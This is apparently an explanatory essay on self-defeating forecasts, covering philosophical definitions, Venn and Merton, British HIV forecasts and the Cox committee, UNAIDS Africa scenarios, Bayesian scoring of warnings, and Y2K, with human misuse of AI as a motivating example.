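# Self-defeating forecasts and published warnings of AI misuse

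## What is a self-defeating forecast?

A self-defeating forecast is one that becomes false, or less probable, because people believe it and act on it. In the standard example, an agricultural economist forecasts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. Growers hear the forecast, believe it, and use their land for other things. So many of them do this that the glut, which would have come without the forecast, never happens, and the price may even rise a little. The philosopher Roger Buck discussed this example in 1963, and Harel (2026) still starts from it in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*.

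A wheat price forecast that leads growers to avoid a bad price is a mild example. Self-defeating forecasts matter more when they predict a harm that the public badly wants to avoid. Forecasts of the HIV epidemic are the usual example, and published forecasts of AI misuse (people deliberately using AI systems to cause harm, for example in cyberattacks, biological attacks or fraud) may be another. If such a forecast alarms people into preventing the harm, the result is good even though the forecast turns out to be false. By contrast, a self-fulfilling forecast becomes true, or more probable, because people believe it and act on it, as when a rumour that a bank is failing makes its depositors rush to withdraw their money.

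### Forecasts, scenarios, warnings and conditions

People use "prediction" for several kinds of statement, and mixing them up causes a lot of confusion about failed predictions. Here is an invented sentence about AI misuse, written four ways.

| Form | The sentence |
|---|---|
| Forecast | There is a 60 percent chance that criminals using AI-cloned voices will steal more than $1 billion from bank customers in 2028. |
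| Scenario | It is late 2028. Criminals using AI-cloned voices have stolen more than $1 billion from bank customers this year, and the big banks are shutting their telephone lines. |
| Warning | Criminals using AI-cloned voices will steal more than $1 billion from bank customers in 2028 unless banks stop accepting a voice as proof of identity. |
| Conditional forecast | If banks still accept a voice as proof of identity in 2028, there is an 80 percent chance that criminals using AI-cloned voices will steal more than $1 billion from their customers that year. |

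A forecast is a statement of what will happen, or how probable it is, all things considered. The 60 percent therefore already includes a guess about what the banks will do. A conditional forecast covers what will happen if a particular condition holds, in this case that the banks leave things as they are. A warning is similar, but it describes what will happen unless someone acts, and it implies that someone should. A scenario is a consistent account of one possible future, offered for planning and usually without a probability.

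Some made-up figures show how the forecast and the conditional forecast come apart. Say the chance of thefts on this scale is 80 percent if the banks keep voice checks and 20 percent if they drop them, and the forecaster thinks there is a two-in-three chance that they keep them. The all-things-considered figure is then (2/3 × 80) + (1/3 × 20) = 60 percent. The forecaster publishes it, the banks take fright, and the chance that they keep voice checks falls to one in four. Now the figure is (1/4 × 80) + (3/4 × 20) = 35 percent. The published 60 went out of date when the banks read it. The conditional 80 is as good as it ever was, though if the banks do drop voice checks nobody will get to test it. (The forecaster could try to publish a figure that already allows for the fright, which is a harder problem than it sounds.)

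### From Jonah to Merton

The idea of a self-defeating forecast is at least as old as the Book of Jonah, in which the prophet tells the people of Nineveh that their city will fall in forty days. He attaches no condition to this forecast, but the king and the people treat it as a warning and repent, on the chance that God will relent. God does relent, which makes Jonah furious.

The nineteenth-century English logician John Venn turned the story into an argument about social science. His *Statistics as Applied to Human Action* was a response to John Stuart Mill, whose ideal was a science that could predict human conduct as astronomers predict the positions of the planets. Venn replied that publishing the Nautical Almanack has no effect on the planets, whereas publishing a prediction about people gives them a new motive. His argument did not rely on free will. He thought the problem came from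 announcing the prediction, not from knowing the outcome. Jonah may know what is going to happen, and may even tell a friend in private, but he cannot announce it to the Ninevites in that form. If he announces that they will be destroyed, they repent and live, but if he announces that they will repent and live, they may not bother to repent. Venn thought Jonah could avoid the problem by making a "hypothetical statement" that provides for either outcome, which amounts to a conditional forecast.

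Venn used the term "suicidal" prophecies for announcements that upset the conditions they rest on, and complained that would-be scientists of human conduct had given them too little attention. In a puzzle about life insurance, he imagined an office with two sets of tables for travellers to Madeira, a high rate for the English and a low rate for consumptives (people with tuberculosis). The office does well enough until the English consumptives notice that they can apply as consumptives and pay less, which upsets the proportions on which both tables rest.

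The American sociologist Robert Merton wrote about suicidal prophecies in 1936, but he became famous for his work on their opposite, the self-fulfilling prophecy. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, imagines the Last National Bank, which is solvent but collapses in 1932 because enough of its depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent. He mentions suicidal prophecies in a footnote, where he calls them an important type but sets them aside. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, calls them the mirror image of the self-fulfilling kind and notes that they have attracted little attention, but leaves them out for lack of space.

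Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the event it predicts the "Oedipus effect". In the myth, an oracle tells Oedipus that he will kill his father and marry his mother, and he fulfils the prophecy by trying to escape it. Biggs lists Popper's term as another name for the self-fulfilling prophecy, which fits the myth, but Popper's definition is broader because a prediction can also influence an event by preventing it. *Popper and the Oedipus effect*, a paper from the Universidade Estadual Paulista in Brazil, also covers self-refuting prophecies. Its main claim is that the effect created inconsistencies in Popper's philosophy of science that he never managed to remove.

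### What the definitions disagree about

Philosophers have mostly called forecasts of both kinds "reflexive predictions", and they have not agreed on what makes a prediction reflexive. Buck set four conditions, which Harel reproduces. In plainer words:

1. The prediction would have had a different truth value if its author had kept it private instead of publishing it, or the other way round.
2. The publication (or the silence) was causally necessary for the people involved to hold the beliefs that moved them.
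3. People believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have done so had they heard it.
4. Something about the publication or its effects was abnormal, or at least came as a surprise to the predictor, to whoever calls the prediction reflexive, or to that person's audience.

The wheat forecast meets all four conditions, provided that at least one person did not foresee the growers' reaction. The fourth condition is a problem for the forecasts that matter most in this report, those published in the hope of preventing the harm they predict. Read strictly, it excludes such a forecast if everyone understood its purpose and it worked as intended.

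Romanos (1973) left both beliefs and surprise out of the definition. He calls a prediction reflexive if its "formulation/dissemination style", meaning its wording and the channel through which it reaches people, is a causal factor in its coming out true or false. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, keeps the emphasis on dissemination but thinks Romanos asked too much by requiring publication to be sufficient for the result. Kopec tightens this requirement to define a class of "strongly reflexive" predictions, where publication is sufficient to make a prediction true when it would otherwise have been false, or the reverse. He then points out that almost no prediction in the social sciences will ever belong to this class, because chance nearly always plays some part.

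His example is an election between Smith and Jones. Smith leads by nine votes among decided voters, and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. Without a forecast, Jones wins only if all ten coins go his way, a chance of 1 in 1,024. If an analyst announces on television that Jones will win, a bandwagon effect will give Jones 18 extra votes. He will then lead by nine, and Smith will need all ten coins. The broadcast would raise Jones's chances from about 0.1 percent to about 99.9 percent. Because it would not guarantee a change in the result, the prediction would not count as self-fulfilling under the strict definition.

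Kopec therefore adds the "weakly reflexive" prediction, one whose publication changes the probability of the event. The prediction is weakly self-fulfilling if publication raises that probability and weakly self-frustrating if publication lowers it. Weak reflexivity comes in degrees. A published forecast that cuts the chance of a large fraud from 60 percent to 35 percent is weakly self-frustrating, even if the fraud then happens.

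Harel argues that Romanos's and Kopec's definitions are both too broad. Suppose a scientist correctly predicts how many newspaper reports about scientific articles will appear next year. Editors who have no view on whether the prediction is true run stories about it because they think it might amuse their readers. Those stories push the total above the predicted number, so the prediction comes out false. The way the scientist spread the prediction was certainly a cause, but nobody heeded it. Harel wants to count only cases in which agents change their behaviour because they believe the prediction.

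Harel's own definition applies to a theory, two predictions that the theory yields about the same quantity at different times, and a group of agents. The theory is self-defeating relative to those predictions and agents if the earlier prediction was true and the later one false, the agents believed the later one, that belief explains their reaction, and the reaction was enough to make the later prediction false. Comparing predictions over time avoids a practical problem with Buck's first condition, which depends on what would have happened if the economist had kept quiet. Nobody can observe that, but somebody can look up whether the economist's model forecast wheat prices correctly before and failed once the growers began to believe it. If the model was already failing before anyone reacted, the growers' reaction is a poor explanation for its failure.

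This check is attractive, but it needs a track record, which a forecaster of wheat prices has and a forecaster of the first AI-assisted attack of some new kind lacks. The second forecaster has to estimate the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if nobody had published the forecast or acted on it.

For forecasts of harm, it seems best to combine the probability from Kopec with the belief from Buck and Harel, which gives the definition in the opening sentence. People often act on a forecast without believing that the harm will happen, as when they buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. When the forecast is a probability, the relevant belief is that the number is right, or close enough to be worth acting on.

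### Scenarios, and why readers take them for predictions

Scenario planners deal with the problem of self-defeating forecasts by saying that they are not predicting anything. Herman Kahn developed the method at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, writing stories about the future as if people living in it had written them. Pierre Wack brought scenarios into business planning at Royal Dutch Shell in 1971. Planners had usually worked from a single "official future", often a trend line that the accounting department had extended. The oil shock of 1973 showed that this approach could fail badly.

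The disclaimer reflects how planners use scenarios. They write them in small sets, often of about three, to test whether a plan would work in all of them. They choose futures that are possible and uncomfortable, and any one of these is unlikely. Attaching probabilities can do harm, because managers who see that one scenario is the most likely are tempted to plan for that one alone, which returns them to a single official future.

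Readers may mistake a published scenario for a forecast. They often see it without the others in the set, and it includes dates and describes events as if they had already happened. Each added detail makes the whole story less probable but easier to picture, and people tend to think a story is more probable when they can picture it easily. Readers also reasonably assume that an author who spends months on one future must think it rather likely. Even people who write about the subject sometimes confuse scenarios with forecasts. A common telling of the HIV example begins with a "scenario" in which a large share of a population becomes infected, and ends with people changing their behaviour and so invalidating the "forecast".

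A scenario can change what people do despite the disclaimer. If readers believe its events are likely and act to prevent them, they can make those events less likely, just as they could with a forecast. But because the scenario gives no probability, nobody can mark the author right or wrong afterwards.

### When the harm does not come

Critics can cite the outcome of a self-defeating forecast as proof that the forecaster was wrong. Merton complained of the reverse problem with self-fulfilling prophecies, where the prophet cites the actual course of events as proof of having been right from the start. Before the year 2000, programmers spent years repairing the way computers stored dates. The date passed without disaster, and some people concluded that the danger had been imaginary. This is an example of the preparedness paradox, in which successful preparation makes a danger look as if it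 had never been serious. People who prevent a disaster can fail to see that they prevented it, just as depositors in a bank run can fail to see that their own withdrawals sank the bank. Biggs holds that this sort of misunderstanding is part of what a self-fulfilling prophecy is.

Anyone whose forecast was simply bad can use the same reasoning as an excuse. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Food production rose, distribution improved, and famine on that scale did not come. According to the blog essay *The Self-Defeating Prophecy (and How it Works)*, Ehrlich later suggested that his predictions may have helped to create the solution. Perhaps they did, but he had also written that the deaths would come "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". That was clearly a forecast and not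 a warning, because he was predicting that even crash programmes would not prevent the deaths, and if they did prevent them, his forecast was wrong on that point.

Kopec explains why counting hits and misses cannot distinguish these cases. The usual way to weigh an observation as evidence for a theory is to divide its probability if the theory is true by its probability if the theory is false. When publishing a forecast guarantees that the event will not happen, the non-event has a probability of 1 whether or not the theory is true. The ratio is therefore 1, and the non-event is no evidence about whether the forecaster understood the danger. When publication only shifts the odds, it can weaken, reverse or strengthen the evidence. Kopec describes three toy elections in which a candidate's victory would be three times as probable if the analyst's theory were true as if it were false. Once the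 voters hear the prediction, that ratio becomes 2, 3/4 or 4, depending on how they react.

A forecast of harm is therefore more likely to turn out false if people take it seriously, and we may learn very little about the forecaster when it does. How, then, should we judge whether such a forecast was good?

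## Did forecasts of HIV prevent what they predicted?

People who argue that a false forecast can do good usually cite HIV. *What we got wrong*, the European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS) review of failed predictions, lists it among the "successful warnings", along with the year 2000 computer problem, acid rain and the ozone layer. According to the review, infections and deaths have returned to their 1990 levels "thanks to United Nations reports painting a bleak picture of the future".

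Forecasts of HIV could have prevented what they predicted only if they came before the changes credited to them and concerned something people could still change. Britain is the best place to check both conditions, since a government committee published a numerical forecast there in 1988 and Parliament kept asking for the results.

### The Cox report and its revision

AIDS is the late stage of HIV infection, when the immune system fails. In March 1988 the British government set up a committee under the statistician Sir David Cox to estimate how many AIDS cases England and Wales should expect. The committee reported on 30 November. According to Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament, it expected 10,000 to 30,000 AIDS diagnoses from 1987 to 1992 and recommended planning for 13,000. It also expected 7,500 to 17,000 deaths by the end of 1992. These figures covered only cases that doctors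 would report to the national surveillance centre. Including unreported cases would have added at least 20 percent.

Both ranges turned out to be too high. The annual figures in Hansard (1994) add up to 6,237 reported cases from 1987 to 1992, less than half the planning figure. That total includes Scotland and Northern Ireland, which the committee left out, so the comparable count would be even lower. Hansard (1996) gives 4,260 deaths in England and Wales from 1986 to 1992, and Hansard (1991) gives another 190 across the United Kingdom before 1986.

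A second committee, under the Cambridge biostatistician Nick Day, revised the forecast early in 1990. Hansard (1990) gives the committee's planning figure as 11,360 cases in England and Wales from 1979 to 1993, with a range of 8,115 to 16,390. For comparison, the whole country had reported 1,227 cases by the end of 1987, according to CDSC's *Human Immunodeficiency Virus Antibody Reports for England Wales and Northern Ireland* (1988), and reported another 7,200 over the next six years, for a total of about 8,400.

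| Forecast for England and Wales | Lower limit | Planning figure | Upper limit | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox: AIDS cases, 1987–1992 | 10,000 | 13,000 | 30,000 | 6,237 (whole UK) |
| Cox: AIDS deaths to the end of 1992 | 7,500 | – | 17,000 | about 4,450 |
| Day: AIDS cases, 1979–1993 | 8,115 | 11,360 | 16,390 | 8,427 (whole UK) |

The number of AIDS cases in England and Wales probably fell outside the Day committee's range, although the total including Scotland is just inside it. Scotland had 357 AIDS deaths between 1986 and 1993, so it must have had at least about that many cases. Subtracting those leaves roughly 8,070 at most for England and Wales, a little below the lower limit.

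The HIV epidemic was half as bad as a government had forecast. The forecast might therefore seem to have been self-defeating, meaning that it helped prevent the epidemic it predicted.

### Infections that had already happened

People develop AIDS years after they catch HIV. OHE (1988), the Office of Health Economics in London, summarised what doctors knew when the Cox committee began work: 15 to 20 percent of people with HIV developed AIDS within about three years of infection and perhaps 30 percent within five. Most of the people who would fall ill by 1992 therefore already had the virus when the committee's report came out.

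Forecasters relied on this delay. In a method called back-calculation, they treat the AIDS cases in any year as the delayed result of infections in all the years before it:

AIDS cases this year = (infections this year × f₀) + (infections last year × f₁) + (infections two years ago × f₂) + …

Here f₀ is the share of people who develop AIDS in the year they catch HIV, f₁ the share who develop it a year later, and so on. Statisticians know the number of AIDS cases in past years and have an estimate of each f, so they can work backwards to the infections that must have produced those cases. They then use the same sum to predict cases over the next few years. Day, Gore and De Angelis (1995) describe this as the central approach behind the 1993 projections for England and Wales. It works for short periods because the first few f's are small, so future infections add few cases.

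The Cox report forecast 13,000 AIDS cases, and there were 6,237. To cause that shortfall, the report would have had to prevent nearly 6,800 cases. It appeared four years before the end of the forecast period, and on the OHE figures about a quarter of people develop AIDS within four years of infection. The report would therefore have had to prevent about 27,000 infections within a few weeks of publication, since preventing an infection in 1991 would have made almost no difference to AIDS cases in 1992. But even the Day committee's highest estimate of the number of people in England and Wales who had HIV at the end of 1988 was lower than 27,000, at 26,400.

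The Cox committee estimated that between 20,000 and 50,000 people in England and Wales had HIV at the end of 1987. The Day committee put the number a year later at between 12,250 and 26,400. Nothing people read in November 1988 could have reduced the number who had HIV in 1987. The simpler explanation seems to be that the Cox committee started from too high an estimate of infections, an ordinary forecasting error and an understandable one when nobody had yet tested a representative sample of the population.

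In a statement recorded in Hansard (1990), the health minister Virginia Bottomley attributed part of the revision, the lower estimate of infections among gay men, to behavioural change. But the Cox committee had already thought that new AIDS cases were growing more slowly, probably because gay men had changed their behaviour from about the mid-1980s. The second committee seems to have found that they had changed it earlier, or more thoroughly, than the Cox committee had allowed for.

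Other estimates also put the turning point before the report. *Correcting the Actual Reproduction Number*, a study of early epidemic growth, uses back-calculated figures in which new HIV infections in the United Kingdom peaked in 1983. Times Higher Education's *New Aids warning as safe sex loses favour* (1994) reports that official estimates put the peak in 1983 or 1984, but researchers at the University of Salford put it in 1987. Even the later date is more than a year before the Cox report. According to the *Unpublished AIDS/HIV quarterly Surveillance Tables* (1989), new reports of people testing positive for HIV had fallen every year since 1986, and new AIDS reports had levelled off or fallen in many regions during 1988.

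The evidence from after publication also fits poorly with the idea that the forecast was self-defeating. If the report had frightened people into safer sex, positive tests should have kept falling. Instead, a table in Hansard (1992) shows that they rose from 1,659 in 1988 to 2,211 in 1990 and 2,440 in 1991. Among gay and bisexual men, they rose from 1,070 to 1,539 over the same three years. Positive tests are a poor measure of new infections, because they depend on who comes forward and may pick up infections that are years old. But Times Higher Education also describes work by mathematicians in Cardiff that found high-risk sex among gay men increasing from 1990.

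Treatment is also unlikely to explain why thousands of forecast AIDS cases never occurred. According to aidsmap's *HIV in the UK*, no effective treatment to prevent AIDS existed before 1996. Zidovudine, the first HIV drug, got its British licence in March 1987 and could extend the lives of people with AIDS, which may explain a few of the forecast deaths that did not occur.

The committee predicted AIDS cases, which past behaviour had mostly determined. It declined to predict the number of future HIV infections, the one figure its readers could have changed, on the grounds that this depended on changes in behaviour that nobody could foresee.

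### What changed behaviour in Britain

Gay men began to change their behaviour in 1983 and 1984, before the Cox report, when Britain had only a handful of AIDS cases and no official forecast. Gay organisations ran their own information campaigns. *Assessing the impact of national anti-HIV sexual health campaigns* compares trends in England between 1971 and 1999 and finds that HIV transmission and syphilis among men who have sex with men fell substantially in 1983 and 1984. It attributes a significant part of the fall in HIV to self-help and awareness.

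Some of the fall might have happened anyway. HIV infections can peak and then decline after the virus enters a new population, because the people at greatest risk tend to catch it first, leaving fewer of them to infect. The drop in syphilis is better evidence that behaviour changed. Syphilis was an old disease, so it would not be expected to decline for this reason in the same two years.

The government was slower to act. *Saying the unsayable* (Garfield, 1995) describes months of argument over the wording of the first newspaper advertisements, which appeared in March 1986. Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, asked whether they had to appear in newspapers, and had "anal intercourse" changed to "rectal sex". Norman Fowler, the health secretary who pushed the campaign through, later conceded that the advertisements had "next to no impact whatsoever". In a survey of about 300 people in Southampton,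 the share who believed that a vaccine against AIDS existed rose from 5 percent before the advertisements to 10 percent after them, which suggests that they may have confused people.

The second campaign, the one people remember, included a leaflet for every household and television advertisements with a falling tombstone and the slogan "Don't die of ignorance". The National Archives' *AIDS health campaign* dates Thatcher's approval of the leaflet to 7 November 1986 and the advertisements to early 1987. This campaign does seem to have changed people's behaviour. *Assessing the impact of national anti-HIV sexual health campaigns* reports that gonorrhoea diagnoses at sexual health clinics fell by 81 per 100,000 men and 43 per 100,000 women during the general campaigns of 1986 and 1987. Genital herpes also fell, and more people who needed no treatment (the "worried well") came to the clinics.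 A comparison of trends cannot prove that the campaign caused these changes, but it is hard to think of another reason why infections would suddenly fall and anxiety rise.

The evidence from HIV diagnoses is weaker than it looks. The National Archives quotes a BBC article reporting that new diagnoses fell by a third in the three years after 1985. General testing began only in October 1985, so the first diagnoses included many people who had caught HIV years before. Diagnoses were likely to fall once clinics had worked through that backlog, whether or not people changed their sexual behaviour.

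All this came before the Cox report, but not before every forecast. By the end of 1985, when Britain had reported about 250 cases, predictions were circulating of 100,000 deaths within five years and perhaps a million by the end of the century. If any forecast led people in Britain to prevent infections, it was more likely one of these than Cox's. Ministers certainly acted amid alarm, as evidence from the United States suggested that the epidemic might soon reach everyone. But the National Archives' account also gives more immediate reasons for them to act, including growing pressure on London hospitals and advice from the chief medical officer, Sir Donald Acheson.

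The prediction that 100,000 people would die of AIDS by the end of 1990 was already wrong before the leaflet was printed, so the leaflet did not prevent those deaths. Only about 30 percent of people who had HIV in 1985 would have fallen ill within five years, which means that 100,000 deaths would have required several hundred thousand people to have the virus already. The Day committee's estimates imply that the real number was below 30,000, so the prediction was too high by a factor of ten or more. It may still have been useful if it helped to get the leaflet printed.

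The response to the Cox report was mostly administrative. The government accepted its figures for planning, arranged annual updates and promised better surveillance, including large-scale anonymous testing. The first centrally funded campaigns aimed at gay men appeared in 1989, soon after the report, which may have helped bring them about. But the report had little apparent effect on funding for public education on HIV, which was £10 million in 1988–89, £12 million the next year and £10 million the year after that. HIV diagnoses among gay men did not fall, averaging 1,300 to 1,400 a year from 1987 onwards. The clearest success of the following years was among people who inject drugs. HIV prevalence in that group peaked in 1990 and then fell rapidly, which aidsmap attributes to needle and syringe exchanges.

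A planning forecast also has to be accurate in a way that a warning does not, because officials who plan for too many patients take money from other patients. Hansard (1992) gives a planning projection of 2,150 AIDS cases for 1992–93, adjusted for late and missing reports. England and Wales had reported 1,260 cases in the previous year.

### Africa in 2025

The EUISS claim is about United Nations reports, so evidence from Britain alone cannot settle it. The UN's best-known attempt to describe the epidemic's future is *AIDS in Africa*, a set of three scenarios to 2025 that UNAIDS, the UN's AIDS programme, published in 2005. Hundreds of people worked on the scenarios, which take the form of a series of lectures, a documentary script and an evening of storytelling. Each has a computer model behind it.

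"Traps and legacies" extends the trends of the time, and aid is plentiful at first but achieves little. In "Tough choices", governments across the continent follow the example of Uganda, then the most successful country at reducing HIV. In "Times of transition", Africa gets comprehensive prevention and treatment as fast as possible, and aid doubles for a generation.

| | Traps and legacies | Tough choices | Times of transition |
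|---|---|---|---|
| New infections, 2003–2025 | 89 million | 65 million | 46 million |
| AIDS deaths, 1980–2025 | 83 million | 75 million | 67 million |
| People living with HIV in 2025, compared with 2003 | over 50% more | about the same | almost half |
| People on treatment in 2025, out of those who need it | just over 20% | just over a third | 70% |
| Cost of HIV programmes, 2003–2025 | $70 billion | $98 billion | $195 billion |

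UNAIDS described these numbers as "explicitly not projections". They come closest to conditional forecasts as this report defines them: 89 million more people will catch HIV if current trends continue, and 46 million will if everyone does everything right.

The end date has now passed, and Africa did not follow any of the three. By the agency's later estimates, AIDS had killed about 44 million people in the whole world by the end of 2024. The most hopeful scenario had 67 million deaths in Africa alone. About 26 million people in sub-Saharan Africa were living with HIV, close to the number in 2003 and roughly twice what "Times of transition" implied. About four in five of them were on treatment. That is far beyond the best scenario, because its 70 percent referred only to people who needed drugs by the standards of 2005, when doctors reserved them for patients whose immune systems were already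 failing. (The United States froze much of its foreign aid in January 2025, so these figures describe the position just before a large shock.)

South Africa's HIV scenarios show how confusing this sort of scoring can be. *Horizon Scanning in South Africa* (Daniels, 2007) summarises a set named after the seasons. In Winter, the worst case, 18 percent of adults would have HIV. In Summer, the best, a strong government response would cut that to 7 percent, preventing 5.9 million infections and 2.5 million deaths between 2005 and 2025. In recent years about one South African adult in six has had HIV, so on that measure the outcome was close to Winter.

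Prevalence counts people living with HIV, most of whom are alive because of the drugs, so treatment keeps it up and deaths bring it down. In Zimbabwe, prevalence fell partly because people died, as *When Did HIV Incidence Peak in Harare, Zimbabwe?* explains, and the rest of the fall came from fewer new infections. Anyone who judges an HIV forecast by prevalence can easily mistake a disaster for a success, or the reverse.

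Changes in sexual behaviour reduced infections in some countries, but those in Uganda, the leading example, had already happened when UNAIDS used the country as a model. Treatment did most to reduce deaths. It also reduced infections, because people whose drugs suppress the virus do not pass it on through sex. UNAIDS had not anticipated this, and in "Traps and legacies" the rush to hand out drugs hinders prevention. Donors paid for much of the treatment, and the two largest sources of money, the Global Fund and the American programme PEPFAR, date from 2002 and 2003.

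The scenarios came too late to have started any of this. They might have helped to keep it going, since one of their main warnings was that interest in AIDS would fade. Showing that would require evidence that donors or health ministers spent more, or spent differently, because they had read the scenarios, or that the scenarios helped persuade a finance ministry. Wide circulation of the book would not be enough.

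A more plausible version of the EUISS claim is that UN reports helped to raise money for treatment and aid. UN agencies had been publishing grim figures on Africa since the 1990s, and campaigners used them to argue for both, so the figures probably had some effect on funding. But "thanks to United Nations reports" credits the reports alone, when the result also depended on campaigners, donors and the chemists who invented the drugs. It also doesn't separate the effect of forecasts from that of counts of people who had already died, which can frighten a government at least as much.

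The number of deaths also counts against reading the outcome as prevention. UNAIDS said that its scenarios ranged from current trends to "the best that can be done", yet deaths were well below the best scenario. Cheaper drugs and wider treatment explain some of the gap, but heeding a warning could not have brought deaths below a true limit on what was possible, so the model must have been too pessimistic somewhere. One likely source of error is its starting estimate of how many people had HIV. In 2007 UNAIDS cut its worldwide estimate from about 39.5 million to 33.2 million, largely because it had better surveys.

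### Were the figures exaggerated?

Some critics think the forecasts were deliberately gloomy. James Chin, an epidemiologist who had worked in the World Health Organization's AIDS programme, accused international agencies and campaigners of distorting the figures to sustain the idea that HIV could spread through general populations everywhere. Fitzpatrick sets out Chin's case with approval in *The authorities have lied, and I am not glad*. Chin calls the British story a "glorious myth", meaning a falsehood told for a good cause, and says agencies "cooked" their estimates and projections.

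He argues that HIV rates are low because most populations never had enough risky sex to sustain an epidemic. If he is right, agencies that exaggerated the danger could take credit when it failed to appear, or, in his phrase, "ride to glory" on falling curves. This is a serious objection to the idea of a successful warning, because the higher the forecast, the more successful the warning appears.

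Elizabeth Pisani, who spent much of a decade working for UNAIDS, denied that its epidemiologists had deliberately overestimated the epidemic. She did admit to "beating up" the figures, which she distinguished from making them up. Fitzpatrick finds the distinction unconvincing, but it is real. A writer can present an honest estimate in the most alarming way, for example by quoting the upper limit or leaving out which groups face most of the risk. Readers still end up with a false belief. Fitzpatrick is not neutral, since he co-wrote the 1987 book *The Truth About the AIDS Panic*, but his article includes an example from the other side that is hard to dismiss. In 1996 the *Guardian* journalist Mark Lawson accepted that the government had misled the public about AIDS and wrote that he was glad it had.

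The charge fits some forecasts better than others. In *Myth 3*, an article in *The Independent* defending the researchers, Connor (1993) agrees that a few early worst-case predictions were exaggerated. He cites a prediction of a million AIDS victims by 1991, attributed to the Royal College of Nursing, but says few AIDS researchers accepted it at the time. The Cox committee, by contrast, opened its conclusions by admitting "considerable uncertainty", due partly to missing data, and Connor complains that newspapers often played this down.

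He makes a good case that the committee was honest. It put its planning figure near the bottom of its range, and when better data arrived, its successor, the Day committee, cut the forecast within fourteen months. People who falsify figures do not usually do this. The first committee's estimate that 2,000 to 5,500 people had caught HIV through heterosexual sex by the end of 1987 was probably too high, but not wildly so. The Day committee reduced it to between 750 and 3,750 for the end of 1988. By March 1992 laboratories had reported 1,769 such infections, and their count certainly missed some.

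Connor's case about accuracy is weaker. He writes that the Day committee's planning figure of 11,360 cases by the end of 1993 had "proved remarkably accurate", but only 8,427 were reported in the whole of the United Kingdom. Adding a fifth for unreported cases gives about 10,100, which makes the figure reasonably close but not remarkably accurate. The Cox committee admitted its uncertainty, but its range for AIDS cases was 20,000 wide and the outcome still fell outside it. The committee also told readers that it would be a "gross error" to take even the lower predictions as grounds for complacency. That may have been sensible advice, but it suggests that the forecast was already turning into a warning.

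The alarm probably did most harm by obscuring who was most at risk. The message of 1987 was that anyone could catch HIV, but more than three-quarters of the people who had died of AIDS in Britain by 1995 were gay men. Garfield reports that in 1990–91 the Health Education Authority spent £1.7 million of its £9.3 million AIDS budget on campaigns for gay men. Chin and Pisani argue that campaigns for everybody also used up money and attention worldwide that people in high-risk groups needed more. The general campaign in Britain probably did reduce other infections, but a defence of the exaggeration based on its results also has to account for the gay men whom the campaign did not address.

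HIV supports part of the usual lesson. Gay men in 1983 and 1984, and the wider public in 1986 and 1987, seem to have changed their behaviour when they learned of a danger, and this probably saved many lives. They were responding to warnings and practical advice, or to their friends' illness, and no numerical forecast is known to have been necessary. But neither the Cox report nor the wild predictions of 1985 proved false because people heeded them. The report came too late, and the predictions would have been false anyway. A real precedent would need a forecast that was roughly right about what would happen if nobody reacted, and that people heard while they could still change the outcome. Finding one requires estimating what would have happened otherwise, and two British committees could not even agree on how many people already had the virus. Whether information about HIV risk changes what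 individuals do is easier to test, and researchers have since done so in trials in Kenya and Malawi.

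## How can a warning that worked be told from a forecast that was wrong?

Suppose two theories disagree about a danger. Theory A puts the chance of a disaster this year at 30 percent if nobody acts and 5 percent if people take precautions. Theory B puts it at 1 percent without precautions and 0.2 percent with them. Someone considers the two theories equally likely. People then take the precautions, and no disaster happens that year. How far should that person's belief in theory A fall?

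Hardly at all. A quiet year had a 95 percent chance under theory A and a 99.8 percent chance under theory B, so belief in A becomes:

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.998) ≈ 49 percent

If nobody had acted, the chance of a quiet year would have been 70 percent under A and 99 percent under the alternative, so a quiet year would lower belief in A to 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.99), or about 41 percent. A disaster would nearly settle the question in favor of A.

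| Belief in theory A, starting from 50% | After a quiet year | After a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| People took precautions | 49% | 96% |
| Nobody took precautions | 41% | 97% |

Waiting for more quiet years is a slow way to tell the two theories apart. If the risk is the same every year and each year is independent of the last, seven quiet years without precautions would bring belief in A below 10 percent. With precautions, it would take 45. When a critic points out that nothing happened and an official replies that this is because everyone prepared, they are arguing over an observation that changes belief in A by only about one percentage point. To get further, they need to look at something for which the two theories make more different predictions.

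### Places that did not prepare

Places where people took no precautions are the obvious ones to check. Suppose ten countries face the same danger independently, none takes precautions, and all ten have a quiet year. Under theory A, the chance of this is less than 3 percent, and under theory B it is 90 percent, so belief in A drops from 50 percent to 3 percent. If all ten had taken precautions, the same quiet year would lower it only to 38 percent.

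The Y2K computer bug comes close to this experiment because every country faced the same deadline. Many programs stored years as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 they might read "00" as 1900. The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem wrote in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that the country had spent about $100 billion on the problem and that the effort was justified. Quiggin, an Australian economist who had expressed doubts in newspapers before the date, thinks most of the money spent worldwide was wasted. His main evidence, in *The Y2K scare* (2004), is what happened in countries that did much less.

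Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the bug was. A British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Much of Eastern Europe almost entirely ignored the problem. But as midnight approached New York, Eastern Europe had evidently come through without serious computer failures, and Italy had no disaster either. Many small American businesses had not prepared and were also fine, apparently because they repaired whatever broke. Quiggin argues that this "fix on failure" approach would have been enough for everything except a few critical systems.

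The Senate committee admitted that the lack of trouble abroad was "somewhat surprising" and offered several explanations. Outsiders had known little about how far other countries relied on computers. Late starters did more repairs in the last two months of 1999 than anyone noticed, using what the early starters had learned. Multinational companies fixed their foreign sites and pushed their host countries to prepare, and some organisations switched to manual operation for the night.

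Some evidence supports the second explanation. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, reports that the cost of repairing a line of code fell from $1 or $2 in 1996 to a few pennies as automated tools improved. He also cites estimates of 1999 Y2K spending per telephone line, a crude adjustment for how much technology each country had: $195 in the United States, $97 in Italy and $38 in Venezuela. Thomas led Deloitte's international Y2K consulting, so he isn't a neutral witness either. On these figures, Italy's spending that year was substantial, at about half the American level per line. And when a supplier fixed its product for American customers, Italian customers often got the repair too.

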